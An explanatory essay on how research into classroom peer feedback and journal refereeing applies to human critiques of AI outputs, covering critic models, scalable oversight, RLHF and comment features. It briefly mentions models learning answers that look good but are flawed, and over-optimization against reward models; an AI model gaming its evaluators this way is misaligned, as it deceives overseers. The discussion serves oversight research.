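# What research on peer review and writing feedback teaches about human-written critiques of AI outputs

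## Written critiques of AI outputs and the terms used to study them

A written critique of an AI output is a comment or set of comments on the faults and merits of something an AI system has produced, such as a summary, an essay, a program or a research plan. AI companies pay people, sometimes thousands at once, to write critiques. They also build critic models, which are language models trained or prompted to write critiques. One example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which was trained to point out bugs in code.

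Researchers have spent decades studying the critiques that teachers, classmates and journal referees write, measuring which comments an author acts on and which improve the work. Whether their findings apply to critiques of AI outputs is an open question. A student can resent a comment, misread it or decide that it is wrong, and it is far from clear what the equivalents are when the author is a language model. Some critiques of AI outputs have human readers, however, and the findings are more likely to apply to those.

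### One critique and its three readers

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a critique of an answer that was supposed to summarize a story's setting. In the story, a quiet king gives no orders and does every job himself, and the last lines thank "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, with the king as the main character and a child as the narrator. A reader who had only skimmed the story might have accepted this answer. The one-sentence critique reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

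A critique like this can have three readers, if a training process counts as a reader.

A person or a model may revise the output. In the Minecraft case, the new version moves the story to "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft" and leaves the rest alone. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. They asked for critiques of 50 to 250 words and forbade the use of language models. Other annotators then used the critiques to edit the answers. One answer explained "tourism marriage" in eight numbered points, and a critic objected that the point about "unique experiences" was generic. A good edit removed that point. A bad edit removed it but also cut a point about the local economy and added advice on vendor prices and marriage law that no critic had asked for. A reviser needs to learn from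 the critique what to change, and preferably also how far the changes should go.

A human judge instead has to decide whether the output is good, or which of two outputs is better. A critique helps the judge by identifying a fault the judge can confirm, in this case by glancing at the story's last line. It doesn't need to suggest a repair. A persuasive but wrong critique is dangerous because it can lead the judge to abandon a correct answer.

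A training process turns the critique into a signal that changes a model. The simplest way is to train a critic model to imitate human critiques, but it then picks up their manner along with their content. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more selective. It uses a language model to reduce human critiques to key points and teaches a grader model to predict such points for new cases. It then rewards the model under training when its own critiques cover those points correctly, so courtesy presumably doesn't affect the reward.

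### Why oversight needs critiques, and why people still write some

Much of the interest in critiques comes from scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance, and they list critiques, labels and reward signals as forms it can take. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) distinguishes outputs that are too hard for any person to judge from those that a specialist could judge but that the model produces in far greater numbers than the few available specialists can read.

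Critiques are relevant to both versions. Saunders and colleagues worry that if evaluators do not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. A critique is meant to help by pointing the evaluator to the flaw, which assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. This is very plausible for a bug reported with a line number, but much less so for a complaint that a long argument is subtly lopsided, because the evaluator may have to reread the whole argument to confirm it.

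Bowman and colleagues describe a family of proposals in which a critic model raises points for the people supervising another model, and people supervise the critic in the same way. They recommend testing these schemes on current systems through "sandwiching." Researchers pick a task that the model does better than an ordinary participant but worse than an expert, have ordinary participants try to supervise the model, and bring in experts only at the end to judge how well the participants did. The evidence is still experimental, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

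Paying people to write critiques needs some justification when critic models exist, because human feedback costs far more. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision in November 2026, Lambert (2025) puts the cost of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the cost of one from a leading AI model at less than a cent. Writing a critique takes a person longer than choosing the better output, so it should cost even more.

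The main argument for still paying people to write critiques is that they make different kinds of errors from models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more critiques dilutes the mistakes of careless annotators, because each makes different ones, but it doesn't correct a blind spot that critiques from a single model may share. Models also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, which is a problem when they act as critics. And researchers need people to supply the standard against which they check a critic model.

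Human critiques are valuable and scarce. Li and colleagues trained on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with a human critique. Some research on human feedback involves no people. Ye and Benton, for example, had a strong language model play the expert. This is a sensible way to save effort, but their results are about an AI's comments and may not hold for a person's.

### The training methods

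Supervised fine-tuning means training a model on prompts paired with good responses. Training makes each successive piece of the response more probable. Lambert gives the example of a model that has only had its initial training on raw text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with further questions about Germany and Italy. After fine-tuning on questions with answers, it generates the answer, Paris. To fine-tune a critic model, researchers use a question and an answer as the prompt and a human critique as the response.

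A reward model scores outputs. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Only the difference affects the prediction, so a single score can't be interpreted by itself. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

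In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, long training against it tends to produce answers that score well without being better. This failure is called over-optimization.

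Reinforcement learning from checkable outcomes replaces the reward model with a test. For example, if a task asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, a program can award 1 for the answer 77 and 0 for any other. Unit tests can score code in the same way. No such test exists for whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear or a short story is good. Critiques are most useful for tasks like these, where a judgment has to be based on reasons.

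A generative reward model writes a critique of the candidate answers and then picks the better one. Developers commonly reward it during training when its verdict matches the human choice. A random guess between two candidates is right half the time, so, as Li and colleagues point out, the model can receive the full reward even when its critique is unreliable.

### Two older literatures on feedback

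Education researchers study the comments that teachers and classmates write on students' work. For example, Nelson and Schunn (2009), in *The nature of feedback*, studied peer reviews from an American history course at the University of Pittsburgh. Students wrote essays of six to eight pages and sent them through an online system to six classmates for anonymous review. The researchers divided the reviews of 24 essays into 1,073 separate comments and labelled the features of each one. They then compared first and second drafts to see whether the writer had made a change in response. This outcome, called implementation, does not measure whether the change improved the essay.

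Scientific refereeing is the other source. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, whose reports help the editor decide whether to publish it and help the authors revise it. Researchers have studied how much referees agree and how many errors they catch, sometimes by planting errors in a manuscript.

Research on peer review and writing feedback applies unevenly to AI critiques. Classroom research is mostly about the reviser, while refereeing research is more useful for understanding the judge. Neither field has a real counterpart to the training process. The closest is a student's learning, which Nelson and Schunn distinguish from performance. Learning shows up in a new assignment, while performance is improvement from one draft of an essay to the next. They measured only performance.

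### The parts of a comment

Most findings in these fields concern particular parts of a comment. Here is a fuller comment on the Minecraft summary, invented so as to contain all of them:

> The king comes across well, but the first sentence leaves out that the story takes place in a video game, so a reader would picture a real medieval kingdom. I suggest adding "in the video game Minecraft" after "medieval kingdom". The rest of the summary might need to change to match.

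| Part | Meaning | In the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | What is wrong | "leaves out that the story takes place in a video game" |
| Localization | Where in the work the fault lies | "the first sentence" |
| Explanation | Why it is a fault, or why a change would help | "A reader would picture a real medieval kingdom" |
| Solution | A specific change | "Add 'in the video game Minecraft' after 'medieval kingdom'" |
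| Suggestion | General advice on what to change | "bring the rest of the summary into line with that" |
| Mitigating praise | Praise attached to a criticism to soften it | "The king comes across well, but" |
| Hedge | A word that marks the critic's doubt | "maybe" |

A comment can also consist only of praise, which differs from mitigating praise. A comment is actionable if the reader can tell from it what to change. The original one-sentence critique is actionable even though it contains only a solution, leaving the problem implicit and giving no localization or explanation.

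Researchers do not all define the parts of a critique in the same way. Nelson and Schunn count any explicit proposal for dealing with a problem as a solution, so their figures for solutions include suggestions. Some parts are also harder to recognise than others. Two people labelled the comments independently, and the researchers measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.92 for telling praise, criticism and summary apart, but only 0.55 for whether a comment explained its problem and 0.51 for whether it explained its solution. The two labellers settled their disagreements by discussion, but findings about explanations still rest on less reliable labels than findings about praise.

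### Effect sizes, odds ratios and kinds of evidence

Studies use different marking scales, so researchers convert gains into a standardized effect size. This is usually Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the marks spread. For example, the first drafts that Nelson and Schunn selected averaged 14.6 points out of 21, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so comments that raised the average by 0.9 points would have an effect size of 0.5. If marks follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move an average essay to about the 69th percentile of the original drafts.

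The effect size d can mislead because it divides a difference in scores by their spread. Nelson and Schunn left out the best-scoring drafts, so the spread in the whole class was probably wider, and the same 0.9 points would have given a smaller d there. The outputs of a single language model may vary very little in quality, in which case a trivial gain can produce a large d.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an author made a change, many studies report an odds ratio. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose authors act on 40% of comments that lack a certain feature, and the feature has an odds ratio of 4. The starting odds are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 2.67, which correspond to a probability of 2.67 / 3.67, or about 73%. Comments with the feature are therefore 1.8 times as likely to lead to a change,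 not 4 times. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare. From a baseline of 1%, an odds ratio of 4 gives a probability of 3.9%.

In the history course, authors acted on 58% of the comments that offered a solution and 48% of those that did not, an odds ratio of about 1.5. This evidence is correlational because the reviewers chose which comments got a solution. The solutions may have helped, but reviewers may also find it easier to propose solutions for small faults, which authors may fix whatever the comment looks like. Researchers can adjust for the size of the fault if they have measured it, but they can't adjust for differences they haven't measured.

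In a randomized study, researchers could take comments that all contain a solution, delete the solution from a randomly chosen half, and compare what authors do. Small faults would then be split about equally between the two halves, so a large enough difference in what authors did would have to come from the solutions. Nelson and Schunn knowingly chose the correlational design because it let them observe a real course with real grades and examine many features at once.

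The choice is easier with language models, because a researcher can give the same model the same draft with and without the solution thousands of times at little cost. A person can read an output for the first time only once, so experiments on human judges usually have to assign different people, or different outputs, to each condition.

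## How much feedback improves work, and which improvement to aim for

In the larger research syntheses, feedback improves performance by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations on average. But the effects vary widely, some feedback does harm, and the studies measure different kinds of improvement. Anyone paying for critiques of AI outputs has to decide which kind they want.

### The average effect and the spread around it

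*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is a meta-analysis that averages 607 effect sizes, based on 23,663 observations. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it, and sampling error could not explain this. If the effects followed a bell curve, an average of 0.41 with a third of cases below zero would imply a standard deviation of about 0.95, more than twice the average. These figures are only a rough guide to written comments, because many of the studies took place outside classrooms and an intervention could be as simple as telling people their score.

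The best-known estimate is much higher. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) reported an average of 0.79 across 12 earlier meta-analyses covering 196 studies. This is probably too high, because the method gave every meta-analysis the same weight, however few studies it contained, and could count a study more than once if several meta-analyses included it. The 0.79 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own table, which lists thirteen averages, from 0.12 for teachers' praise to 1.24 for feedback to special-education students, with a simple mean of only 0.53.

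Hattie later co-wrote *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), which went back to the original studies. It combined 994 effects from 435 studies and found an average of 0.55, with 17% of the effects negative. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48. Some of those values came from studies that used music as a reward, including one effect of 11.98, which is implausibly large for any teaching method. The lower average is fairly precise (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.51), but sampling error could not explain about 83% of the variation between the remaining results, so the average is a poor prediction for any one project.

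Even 0.48 may be too high. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42, while those that only compared people before and after feedback averaged 0.63, presumably because people also improve with practice. Journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations (0.49 against 0.36), which suggests that smaller effects are less likely to appear in journals. The evidence is also old, with half of the effects dating from 1985 or earlier.

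The content of the feedback made a large difference. Rewards and punishments had an average effect of 0.24, and feedback that marked answers right or wrong and supplied the correct ones averaged 0.46. What Wisniewski and colleagues call high-information feedback, which also helps learners monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation as they work, averaged 0.99, but that average comes from only 42 effects. Like high-information feedback, a good written critique explains what went wrong and how to do better, but a typical critique of an AI output includes nothing about managing one's attention.

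Two meta-analyses deal with writing specifically. *Formative Assessment and Writing* (Graham, Hebert and Harris, 2015) covered grades 1 to 8 and counted only effects on writing quality. Feedback from adults had an average effect of 0.87, compared with 0.62 for pupils' assessments of their own work, 0.58 for feedback from classmates and 0.38 for feedback from computers. The computer figure comes from four studies, two of which had weaker designs than the rest, and all four predate modern language models. More surprisingly, pupils gained about as much from assessing their own work as from their classmates' feedback.

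The second, *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing* (Huisman et al., 2019), combined 24 studies of university students using Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples. Peer feedback had an effect of 0.91 compared with no feedback (confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), but only 0.33 compared with self-assessment (0.01 to 0.64). Both intervals are wide. Peer and teacher feedback appeared similarly effective, but the interval for that comparison ran from −0.44 to 1.36, so either could have a large advantage.

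The choice of comparison matters at least as much for AI outputs. A language model may improve its answer when told to check and rewrite it, even without a critique. A project that compares the revised answer only with the first draft therefore credits the critics with any improvement the model could have made alone. The fairer baseline is the model's unaided revision, especially when human critiques are expensive.

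### Why some feedback does harm

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain why the effects of feedback vary so much. People can attend to only a few things at once, and feedback changes what they attend to. They may think about how to do the task, how hard to work at it, or themselves and what the feedback implies about their ability. The theory predicts that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task towards the self. For example, a writer who is told that one paragraph contradicts another will probably compare the two, but if the comment calls the writer careless, they may think about how to defend themselves instead of how to fix the essay.

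The averages fit this account. In Hattie and Timperley's table of Kluger and DeNisi's results, feedback that posed little threat to self-esteem had an average effect of 0.47, compared with 0.08 for feedback that posed a serious threat. Feedback designed to discourage people lowered their performance (−0.14), and praise was also associated with smaller effects. However, these averages come from different sets of studies, so the threatening feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

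One row of the table needs correcting. Kluger and DeNisi found an average effect of 0.43 when feedback included the correct solution and 0.25 when it did not. Hattie and Timperley mislabel these as the effects of telling people that they are correct or incorrect, and conclude that feedback works better when it is about correct responses. That reading would be a reason to ask critics to focus on what the author did well, whereas the original result is a reason to ask them for the right answer.

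Feedback had an average effect of 0.55 on tasks that were not complex and only 0.03 on very complex ones. This is the most worrying result for scalable oversight, because oversight research is mostly about complex tasks. It is a reason to test critiques on hard tasks before assuming that success on easy ones will carry over. It is far from proof that critiques of difficult work fail, since Kluger and DeNisi considered the influence of task characteristics poorly understood, and few of their tasks resembled revising a research plan.

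Hattie and Timperley sort feedback into four levels according to what it addresses:

- **The task.** The comment is about the work itself. Their example is "You need to include more about the Treaty of Versailles."
- **The process.** The comment is about the method used to do the work, such as a strategy for finding errors.
- **Self-regulation.** The comment prompts students to monitor their own work. A teacher might remind a student that they know what the opening of an argument needs, and ask them to check their first paragraph for it.
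- **The self.** The comment is about the person, as in "You are a great student."

Hattie and Timperley argue in "The Power of Feedback" that comments about the self help least, and that comments about process or self-regulation do most for deep understanding. Comments about the task help when they lead to better strategies, which Hattie and Timperley think happens too rarely. Feedback that covers only minutiae may also lead students to focus on those and neglect the larger problem.

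It is unclear how much of this applies to a language model. A model has no obvious equivalent of self-esteem to protect, but it learned from text in which people react badly to insults, and it may imitate them. This is easy to test by rewording the same critique. A human judge who reads a critique of a model's answer did not write the answer, so probably has little reason to feel threatened, except perhaps when the critique contradicts a verdict the judge has already given. The theory applies most directly to the critics, who are people doing a task and, in many projects, get feedback on their critiques.

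### Four outcomes that need not go together

A project might call a critique successful for at least four reasons: the author likes it, the author implements it, the new draft is better than the old one (the revision gain), or the author learns from it and does better on the next task. There is only weak evidence that the earlier outcomes in this list predict the later ones.

Hattie and Timperley cite research by Ashford and Cummings (1983) that found people like to get feedback on their performance even if it has no effect on that performance. In their meta-analysis *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) treat performance, students' perception of the feedback and their dispositions towards learning as separate outcomes. In an AI project, the equivalent measure of perception is a rating of the critique, usually from another annotator.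 Ratings are easy to collect and may catch lazy work, but a critique can also get a high rating because it is pleasant to read.

A change also doesn't necessarily make the draft better. *The Effects of Providing and Receiving Peer Feedback on Writing Performance* (Wu and Schunn, 2021) lists several studies in which students who received more comments made more changes. Yet one of the studies it cites, Cho and Cho (2011), found no benefit to the quality of the draft from receiving comments. These studies involved different students and assignments, so they don't show the same changes failing to help. But changes could fail to help if the comments don't address the aim of the assignment. Hattie and Timperley describe teachers who asked students to write a story that created a mood, then commented on spelling, presentation and length. A student could follow all of those comments without making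 the story any better at creating a mood.

Implementation is probably even weaker evidence that a critique was sound when the author is a model. Students can reject comments they think are wrong, so acting on one is some evidence that it made sense. A model told to apply a critique is likely to try to apply all of it, including the mistakes. The changes can also be hard to trace. Even with student essays, Wu and Schunn found that 12% of the comments calling for a change were too vague to tell whether the author had made it. A language model may rewrite a whole answer in response to one remark, which makes it even harder to tell which edits the critique caused.

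A better draft doesn't guarantee better work next time. Hattie and Timperley describe a study by Thompson (1998) in which students improved on the questions they had received feedback about but did not use that feedback on other questions. They also describe an experiment by Simmons and Cope (1993) with LOGO, a programming language in which students steer a "turtle" around a screen. Immediate, very specific feedback on each attempt to rotate the turtle kept students from building up an estimate of the angle. With less of this feedback, they used strategies that considered more of the problem.

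Wu and Schunn tested the link between revising and learning in a real course, with 185 students at two American high schools. Each student wrote an essay analysing the rhetoric of a short passage, reviewed four classmates' essays, revised their own, and later wrote a similar essay about a different passage. Experts scored the first drafts of both essays, and the improvement from one to the other was the main measure of learning. The researchers also counted the comments each student gave, received and implemented, and all the revisions each student made, whether or not a comment prompted them.

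The total number of revisions a student had made significantly predicted the quality of their next essay, and so did the number of comments they had written for others about higher-level matters such as argument and evidence. The number of comments they had implemented did not, once the researchers controlled for the other counts. This could mean that students learn more from finding and fixing problems than from following instructions.

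The evidence for that interpretation is stronger for some aspects of writing than for others. For argument, evidence and organization, the standardized coefficient was 0.15 for implemented comments and 0.18 for all revisions. Only the second was statistically significant, but the two are too close to show that only one kind of change matters. For grammar and other details of language, the coefficients were much further apart, at −0.03 and 0.19. These results are correlational, and students who revise a lot may simply be the ones trying hardest.

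A student who reads a comment may remember it, but a language model that revises an answer typically retains nothing for the next user unless the developer stores the critique or trains on it. Training on the revised answers is one way to carry the improvement over to new prompts, but some revisions are more useful for this than others. Correcting the date of a battle improves one answer, while correcting a habit of stating uncertain dates as facts could improve thousands if the training examples make the habit visible.

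### How the choice changes the ideal critique

Suppose a model has to summarize a report on a city's buses. It writes, "Cutting fares raised ridership by 12%." In fact, the report says that ridership rose by 12% in a year when the city cut fares and also opened two new routes, and it doesn't try to separate their effects. The summary is otherwise accurate, apart from a wordy last sentence. These invented critiques each suit a different outcome:

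| Outcome | Measure in an AI project | A critique that would do well |
|---|---|---|
| The reader likes the critique | Rating of the critique | "This is a clear and well-organized summary that picks out the main finding. It might benefit from slightly more nuance about the causes." |
| Implementation | Edits made in response | "Change 'in the event that' to 'if' in the last sentence." |
| Revision gain | Quality of the revised answer, compared with an unaided revision | "Replace the claim about fares with 'Ridership rose by 12% in a year when the city cut fares and opened two routes.'" |
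| Learning | Quality of answers to new prompts after training | "The report describes two changes in the same year and cannot tell which one mattered. Before stating a cause, check that the source has evidence for it." |

The first critique is pleasant but nearly useless, because it never identifies the false claim. The second will certainly produce an edit but leaves the error in place. A project that rewarded critics only for ratings or edits would encourage critiques like these, though its managers might believe they were paying for better answers.

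The choice between the last two is harder, since both are good critiques. The replacement sentence is safer if the only aim is to fix this summary. A model that reads the general advice might remove the ridership figure or add a paragraph about causation, when it only needed to change one sentence. But the replacement sentence doesn't explain what was wrong, so it gives less information to a training process that uses the critique itself. In Hattie and Timperley's terms, it addresses only the task, while the general advice also addresses the process. Nobody has shown that their ranking of the levels holds for training language models, so a project whose goal is learning should compare the two kinds of critique on new prompts.

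So whoever writes the instructions has to choose the outcome first. A critic told to "be specific and constructive" still doesn't know whether to write the replacement sentence or the general advice. Even a length limit depends on the outcome. The replacement critique is about twenty words long, so the 50-word minimum that Wang and colleagues set for HelpSteer3 would force the critic to add something, and a reviser might act on the addition. In a critique meant for training, the critic could use the extra words for an explanation.

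A project can ask for both a fix and a general lesson, but should put them in separate fields so that it can give the reviser only the fix and test whether the lesson helps in training. It also needs to measure its target outcome on at least a sample of cases. If ratings predict how much revision improves the work on a particular kind of task, the project can use ratings alone for the remaining cases of that kind.

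Critiques for human judges should be measured differently, by whether judges reach the right verdict more often with the critique than without it. For the bus summary, the most useful critique would quote the line of the report that mentions the new routes.

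## What each comment should contain

The usual advice is that each comment should name the problem, say where it is, explain it and propose a fix. The University of Pittsburgh's *Learning From Peer Feedback and Peer Assessment*, a guide for teachers, recommends prompts that ask for a clearly defined problem, the reason it is a problem and a suggestion, rather than a quick list of many faults. Research on individual comments supports some of this advice. Saying where a problem is helps writers understand it, and explaining it seems to help them make the change. The results for proposed fixes conflict, and the comments that students act on most readily do not always improve their work.

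### Whether the writer understands the problem

Of the ten features that Nelson and Schunn tested in the history course, only offering a solution made a significant difference. Comments with a solution were followed by a change 58% of the time, compared with 48% for the others. Giving a location (55% against 54%) and explaining the problem (52% against 55%) made little difference. Even the result for solutions is weak, because its p-value was 0.03 and a researcher who runs ten independent tests on features that have no effect has a 26% chance of getting at least one p-value that low.

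Nelson and Schunn suspected that a comment's features lead to revision indirectly, by helping the writer understand the problem. After revising, students had to tell each reviewer how helpful the comments had been, and Nelson and Schunn searched these replies for signs of confusion or disagreement. Writers made changes for 69% of the comments when they understood the problem, but only 46% when they misunderstood it. Agreement seemed to matter less. Writers made changes for 66% of the comments when they agreed there was a problem and 55% when they disagreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

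Location, solutions and summaries went with better understanding, while explanations of the problem went with worse:

| Feature | Problem understood with it | Problem understood without it | Sample (with, without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 83% | 59% | 93 and 56 comments |
| Solution | 82% | 68% | 61 and 88 comments |
| Summary of the essay | 100% | 84% | 19 and 26 reviews |
| Explanation of the problem | 62% | 79% | 42 and 105 comments |

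The result for location is the strongest statistically (p = 0.001) and the easiest to explain. A student who reads that the transitions are weak may check the first few, find nothing wrong and give up, even though the weak ones come later in the essay. Summaries probably help by showing how the reviewer understood the essay. If the reviewer has misread a hypothesis, the writer can see why the criticism doesn't seem to fit. A critique of an AI output could also open with a one-sentence summary. This might be most useful to a judge, who needs to know whether the critic misread the answer.

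Nelson and Schunn found that location hardly affected the number of changes, but they could easily have missed an effect of the size their other results suggest. Location helped understanding, and understanding went with more changes. If location works only through understanding, its expected effect on changes is about 0.24 × 0.23, or 5.5 percentage points. They compared 294 comments that had a location with 168 that did not, which gives a margin of error of more than 9 points in either direction.

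The samples for understanding are even smaller, because many students skipped the replies. The coders also counted a writer as having understood unless the reply indicated otherwise, so a student who was confused but didn't say so was counted as having understood. These results are also correlations, and reviewers may find it easier to give a location for problems that are easy to understand anyway.

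### More changes or better changes

Patchan, Schunn and Correnti (2016), in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, also asked whether each change improved the paper. They coded more than 7,500 comments from 351 reviewers to 189 authors. *Understanding the Effects of Receiving Peer Feedback for Text Revision* (Patchan and Schunn, 2016) describes the larger project. Students in an introductory psychology course wrote three-page papers on whether a news website had reported a psychological study accurately, and four classmates reviewed each paper. Two writing experts compared the drafts. They counted a comment as implemented if the author seemed to have tried to make a change in response, even if the attempt failed. They scored the change 1 if it improved the paper and 0 if it made no difference or made the paper worse.

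The two outcomes differed most clearly for comments that gave a location. Authors were more likely to act on these comments, but the resulting changes were less likely to improve the paper. Authors were less likely to act on comments about what Patchan and colleagues call high prose (roughly, clarity and flow), but the changes they did make were more likely to be improvements. Changes in response to comments on substance were also more likely to help.

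A plausible reason is that small faults are easier to locate. A critic can point to a misspelled word, but a missing counter-argument has no obvious place in the text. The researchers accounted for whether a comment concerned substance, high prose or low-level prose, but these categories are broad, and the located comments within each may still have been about smaller faults. The quality figures also cover only the comments that authors acted on, and an author who takes the trouble to work out which passage an unlocated comment refers to may also revise carefully. So the result is a poor reason to tell critics to leave locations out.

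Whether locations helped overall depends on the sizes of the two effects. In an invented example, locations raise the number of changes from 50 to 60 per 100 comments and lower the share that are improvements from 50% to 45%. Improvements then rise from 25 to 27. If the share falls to 40% instead, improvements drop to 24. A project that counted only changes would record the same rise, from 50 to 60, in both cases.

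A project that requires critics to give the location of each fault should watch for critics favouring faults that are easy to point to. It could ask them to choose the most important fault first, then find the best place to attach the comment. If the fault is an omission, critics can mark where the missing material should go.

The results for solutions are harder to interpret. Comments that offered a solution were less likely to be followed by a change in this course, but more likely to be in the history course. Both results are correlational, and neither group of researchers separated specific solutions from general suggestions, so the results could differ because the two courses had different mixes of them. A student may ignore "add more evidence" because it means an afternoon of work, but accept a replacement sentence within seconds.

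Whether authors implement a comment also depends a lot on factors other than the comment itself. Patchan and Schunn found that differences between authors accounted for 40% of the variation in how much criticism they implemented, and differences between reviewers for only 5%. If one language model revises every output, this variation between authors disappears, and the wording of the critique may matter more.

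### Why the findings on explanations conflict

*From feedback to revisions* (Wu and Schunn, 2020) had a much larger sample than the history course. As in their study of revising and learning, the writers were 185 students at two American high schools. Four classmates reviewed each essay on eight dimensions. The reviews contained 6,507 separate comments, of which 3,605 called for a change. The main analysis covered comments that had a reply from the writer and concerned higher-level matters, such as argument and evidence. Of these, 1,550 described a problem and 1,229 gave advice, and many did both.

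Writers were again more likely to implement comments they understood, and this time also comments they agreed with. The odds ratios were 3.8 for understanding the problem, 3.6 for agreeing with the problem, 2.7 for understanding the advice and 4.4 for agreeing with the advice. Wu and Schunn write that understanding the problem made a change 3.8 times as likely, but 3.8 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of probabilities would be smaller.

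Students' odds of understanding a problem were 7.6 times higher when the comment offered a specific solution. This estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1 to 56), because only 9% of these comments contained a solution and students understood 93% of the problems anyway. Apart from this link to understanding, solutions did not significantly affect whether students made a change.

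Explanations had almost no effect on understanding (odds ratio 1.04), but students were more likely to act on comments that contained them. The odds ratio was 1.78 for comments describing a problem, which would raise a 50% chance of revision to 64%, and 2.06 for comments giving advice.

So the conflict with the history course is narrower than it looks. In that course, explanations were associated with less understanding and no clear difference in the number of changes. The results still disagree about implementation, because the counts from the history course are compatible with an odds ratio between roughly 0.6 and 1.4, and the odds ratio of 1.78 lies outside that range.

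One proposed reason is that novices explain badly. Nelson and Schunn cite Tseng and Tsai (2006), who found that long explanations from tenth-grade classmates were associated with worse writing, and Bitchener and colleagues (2005), who found that a teacher's explanations in a five-minute meeting helped adult migrants. This reason is plausible, but it can't explain why explanations from high-school students did better than those from undergraduates.

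Wu and Schunn suggest that a good rubric helps reviewers write explanations that others can follow. Their reviewers had eight scales, each describing strong, middling and weak essays. The undergraduates had three broader dimensions, but their instructions also told them to explain why something was a problem. If the rubrics explain the difference between the studies, it is probably because they help a critic recognise a fault, since both groups were encouraged to explain. This is a guess, because neither study varied the rubric.

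Chance and selection together make the negative result unconvincing. In the history course, writers misunderstood 16 of the 42 explained problems. At the rate for unexplained problems, they would have misunderstood about 9, and a difference of roughly seven could be due to chance. Reviewers may also choose to explain the problems that are hardest to see, so writers could misunderstand explained problems more often even if each explanation reduced confusion.

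*From plans to actions* (Wu and Schunn, 2021) provides more evidence in favour of explanations. In the study, 125 students from nine schools used a planning tool that listed every comment and let them choose whether to fix the problem or ignore the comment. They then made a change in response to 85% of the comments they had planned to act on and 43% of those they had planned to ignore.

The odds that a student would plan to fix a problem were roughly twice as high when a comment offered a solution, and 71% higher when it offered a suggestion. The odds of an actual change were 81% higher when a comment included an explanation. The researchers also compared 589 comments that gave both advice and an explanation with 1,119 that gave only advice. Students were equally likely to plan to act on either kind, but the odds of a change were 73% higher when there was an explanation. This study used the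 same kind of assignment and very similar rubrics as the two-school study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the settings had differed.

These results suggest that advice helps persuade a student to act, while an explanation helps the student follow through. Wu and Schunn speculate that students remember an explained comment more easily when revising. Neither point obviously applies to a language model, which doesn't usually need persuading when instructed to revise and has the critique in front of it while it writes. An explanation might still help the model by specifying what a good fix has to achieve, but that would be a different mechanism from the one proposed for students.

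### Experiments that change the comments

Researchers have rarely varied the features of comments experimentally. Wu and Schunn (2020) describe one controlled experiment, by Strijbos and colleagues (2010), in which students received different kinds of feedback and revised a text containing planted errors. The kind of feedback affected how adequate students found it and how willing they were to use it, but these opinions did not predict how well they revised. The result may not hold for students revising a weak argument in their own essay, because the planted errors were surface faults in someone else's text, which are easy to fix whatever one thinks of the feedback.

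Experiments are much easier with models. *Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), an early example, had a single model write an answer, comment on it and revise it. It compared specific comments, such as advice to avoid repeated calculations in a loop, with generic ones, such as advice to make the code more efficient, and with no comments at all. For reversing the sentiment of a review, the score was 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. For speeding up code, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

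The comparison shows that specific feedback helped, but by very different amounts on different tasks. Specific comments differed from generic ones in several ways at once, so we can't tell which part of a specific comment helped. The model also wrote the comments itself, and could reasonably have guessed some of their content from a generic prompt. A human critic may know something the model doesn't, in which case a generic comment would lose more useful information.

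Later tests used stronger models. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 difficult problems, each with a checklist for marking the answer. Most models made little progress when they tried to improve their answers without guidance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 percentage points. With targeted feedback, the large models came close to perfect scores within five rounds. But feedback based on the marking checklist also shows a model what its answer will be marked on, and few human critics will have such a complete list.

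In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a feedback model with access to nearly complete correct answers commented on another model's attempts. The second model improved, but it still failed to correct some of its mistakes after repeated rounds. The models in both tests are now well behind the best available, and current ones may apply comments more reliably.

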